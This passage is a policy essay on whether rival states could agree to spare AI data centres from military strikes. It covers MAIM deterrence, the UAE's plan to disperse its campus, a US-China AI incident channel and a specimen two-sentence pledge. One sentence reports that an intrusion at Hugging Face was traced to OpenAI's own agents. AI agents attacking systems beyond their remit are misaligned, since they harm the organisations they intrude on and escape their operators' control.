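Hendrycks and colleagues advised building large data centres far from cities, following the example of the nuclear powers, which put many of their missile silos in remote places. Distance would make an attack less deadly and easier to interpret. If the factories and refineries that German crews missed in August 1940 had been two hundred miles from London, nobody could have confused an attack on them with an attack on the city.

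The law has a similar rule for military sites. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires governments to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to try to move civilians away from them, "to the maximum extent feasible". That condition leaves governments a good deal of freedom. The article also does not apply to a company campus that no army uses or intends to use. MAIM's advice goes further than the law because it covers commercial sites that frighten a rival.

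Remoteness makes a site easier to recognise, but it also gives an enemy less reason to hold back from attacking it. A government that would hesitate to bomb a building in a suburb might be willing to bomb one in a desert, particularly if it expected a mild reaction to the loss of machines. MAIM's supporters would accept this, since their system depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects. For the same reason, they want states to agree formally not to fortify their data centres, and cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. They warn that even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival. A state that only wants nobody to attack its data centres has less reason to take the advice.

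### The UAE's plan to disperse its campus

The United Arab Emirates appears to be moving in the opposite direction. It had planned a single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the project would probably become a network of data centres spread across the country, some of them underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to the report, officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', inside mountains. The new design also included interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam them.

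Reuters based this on six unnamed sources, not on an announced decision. G42, which leads the project, said work was going as planned. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, noted that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. The first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster, was expected to go ahead on its original site with some added protection.

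If the UAE does this, a limit that spared its AI sites would be harder to see. Observers would notice if an attacker left one famous campus alone through a month of heavy bombing, but twenty smaller sites would look much like the country's other data centres. Suppose an attacker wants to spare them and correctly identifies each one 95 per cent of the time. It would identify all 20 correctly only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If it hit three of the 20, an observer couldn't easily tell whether it was trying to spare AI sites and making mistakes or had no such limit.

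The new defences would also make it harder for an observer to tell what an enemy had aimed at. An interceptor battery is an ordinary military target, so an enemy could lawfully aim at one beside a server hall and hit the hall by accident. Stargate already has this problem because its desert site, though far from any city, is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

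Dispersal does help a limit in some ways. Losing one site of 20 is a smaller shock than losing the only campus, so a stray hit would be less likely to end all restraint. Each small site is also a less tempting target. And if the UAE moved its military data into mountains, an enemy that wanted to hit only military computing would know where to aim, and could show that it was leaving the commercial sites alone. This would work only if the armed forces stayed out of the commercial sites and Iran believed that they had.

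The Emirati government is probably right to put protection first. Iran has never offered to spare the UAE's data centres, and a government can't be expected to leave a campus exposed just to make an enemy's restraint easier to see. The worry about fortification in MAIM also has less force here, since Iran threatened the campus as a reprisal for American threats and did not claim to fear what the UAE might build there. If the two countries ever wanted a limit, a list of protected sites could restore much of the clarity that dispersal removes, because an attacker with 20 sets of coordinates would not have to recognise the buildings.

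### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference may be only one of style. The wording could matter if one side argued that an accident with an ordinary system fell outside the agreement.

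According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the dialogue was due to meet by November. The channel was still under development on 12 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as covering serious incidents involving each country's own models. No report of its use had appeared by late November.

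If the channel works as described, it would be useful after an accident like July's intrusion at Hugging Face, because Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing demanded an answer. But a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI needed days to trace that attack to its own agents. The channel also doesn't seem to cover deliberate attacks. Neither government has said it would use the channel to explain a strike on a data centre or to tell the other which sites it means to spare.

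The best precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to help it. Without that message, they might have thought that the United States was joining the war. A hotline works well when one side needs to explain an action that the other can already see.

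A communication channel only helps if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government can also use the channel to lie, for example by blaming runaway AI agents for an attack it ordered.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. A limit that only one side has described in public is weak, because the other side can later say it understood something different.

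### A specimen pledge

The strongest features of these measures would fit into two sentences. Suppose two states with large AI industries signed this:

*Neither state will strike with missiles, bombs or drones, or help anyone else to strike, any of the 20 or fewer data centres whose outlines the other gives it each 1 January, whatever work goes on there. A state whose weapon hits a listed site by accident will tell the other within 24 hours, and this pledge will remain in force.*

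The limit on targets is a difference of kind, because a site is either on the list or off it. The number of sites, twenty, is arbitrary. The limit would fail if the two sides had to guess that number, but states that can talk don't need a number that stands out. The limit on weapons is also a difference of kind, because the pledge bans only those that leave debris.

Both sides can see whether a missile landed inside an outline, but they can't always see who helped to launch it. Enforcing the ban on helping others would be as hard as settling who was responsible for Western missiles fired into Russia. The pledge permits sabotage and cyberattacks because a promise not to carry them out would be much harder to check. Critics could fairly call this an invitation to sabotage, but MAIM's supporters would probably see it as an advantage, since states could still threaten a dangerous project without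 bombing it.

Whether the spared category is worth attacking depends on what each side lists. If a state lists its frontier AI campuses, its rival gives up a great deal by signing, and the rival's restraint in a war would be meaningful. But the rival would also be under the most pressure to break its word over these sites. A state that expected a rival's AI project to end its own independence would be unlikely to sign, or to keep the promise if it did.

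A limit of 20 listed sites helps the weaker side, which might protect all its most important sites while the stronger side had to choose among its own. The stronger side might object that it could protect a smaller share of its sites. States with almost no large data centres, such as Iran, would gain little from any such pledge. The pledge also would not cover the Stargate site in the UAE unless the UAE were a party. A third country would have to negotiate its own list with a possible attacker, which might ask in return that no American forces use the listed sites.

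**Does it survive one violation?** The pledge's second sentence is meant to ensure that it does. Suppose each side carries out 1,000 strikes in a war, and each strike has a one-in-a-thousand chance of straying onto a listed site. Each side then has about a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one by accident, so a pledge that ended at the first hit would probably not last the war. But the sentence also gives an attacker an excuse. An enemy that reported a second and third "accident" at the same campus would be eroding the limit a little at a time. The victim would have to decide when to stop believing these reports, because no wording can settle that in advance.

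The words "whatever work goes on there" are the hardest to defend. They prevent arguments about what the chips are doing, as the 1988 agreement does for nuclear sites, but they also let an army run its targeting systems from 20 safe buildings. A government losing soldiers to those systems would soon want to bomb the buildings, and the law of war might allow it.

The alternative is to ban military work at listed sites and inspect them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might one day examine a data centre's code and report whether the owner was keeping its promises, without revealing any secrets. They call this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, which one of them might have built. Until something like it exists, two states would have to choose between a promise they can check and one an army can't exploit. The cap of 20 at least limits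 how much an army could hide.
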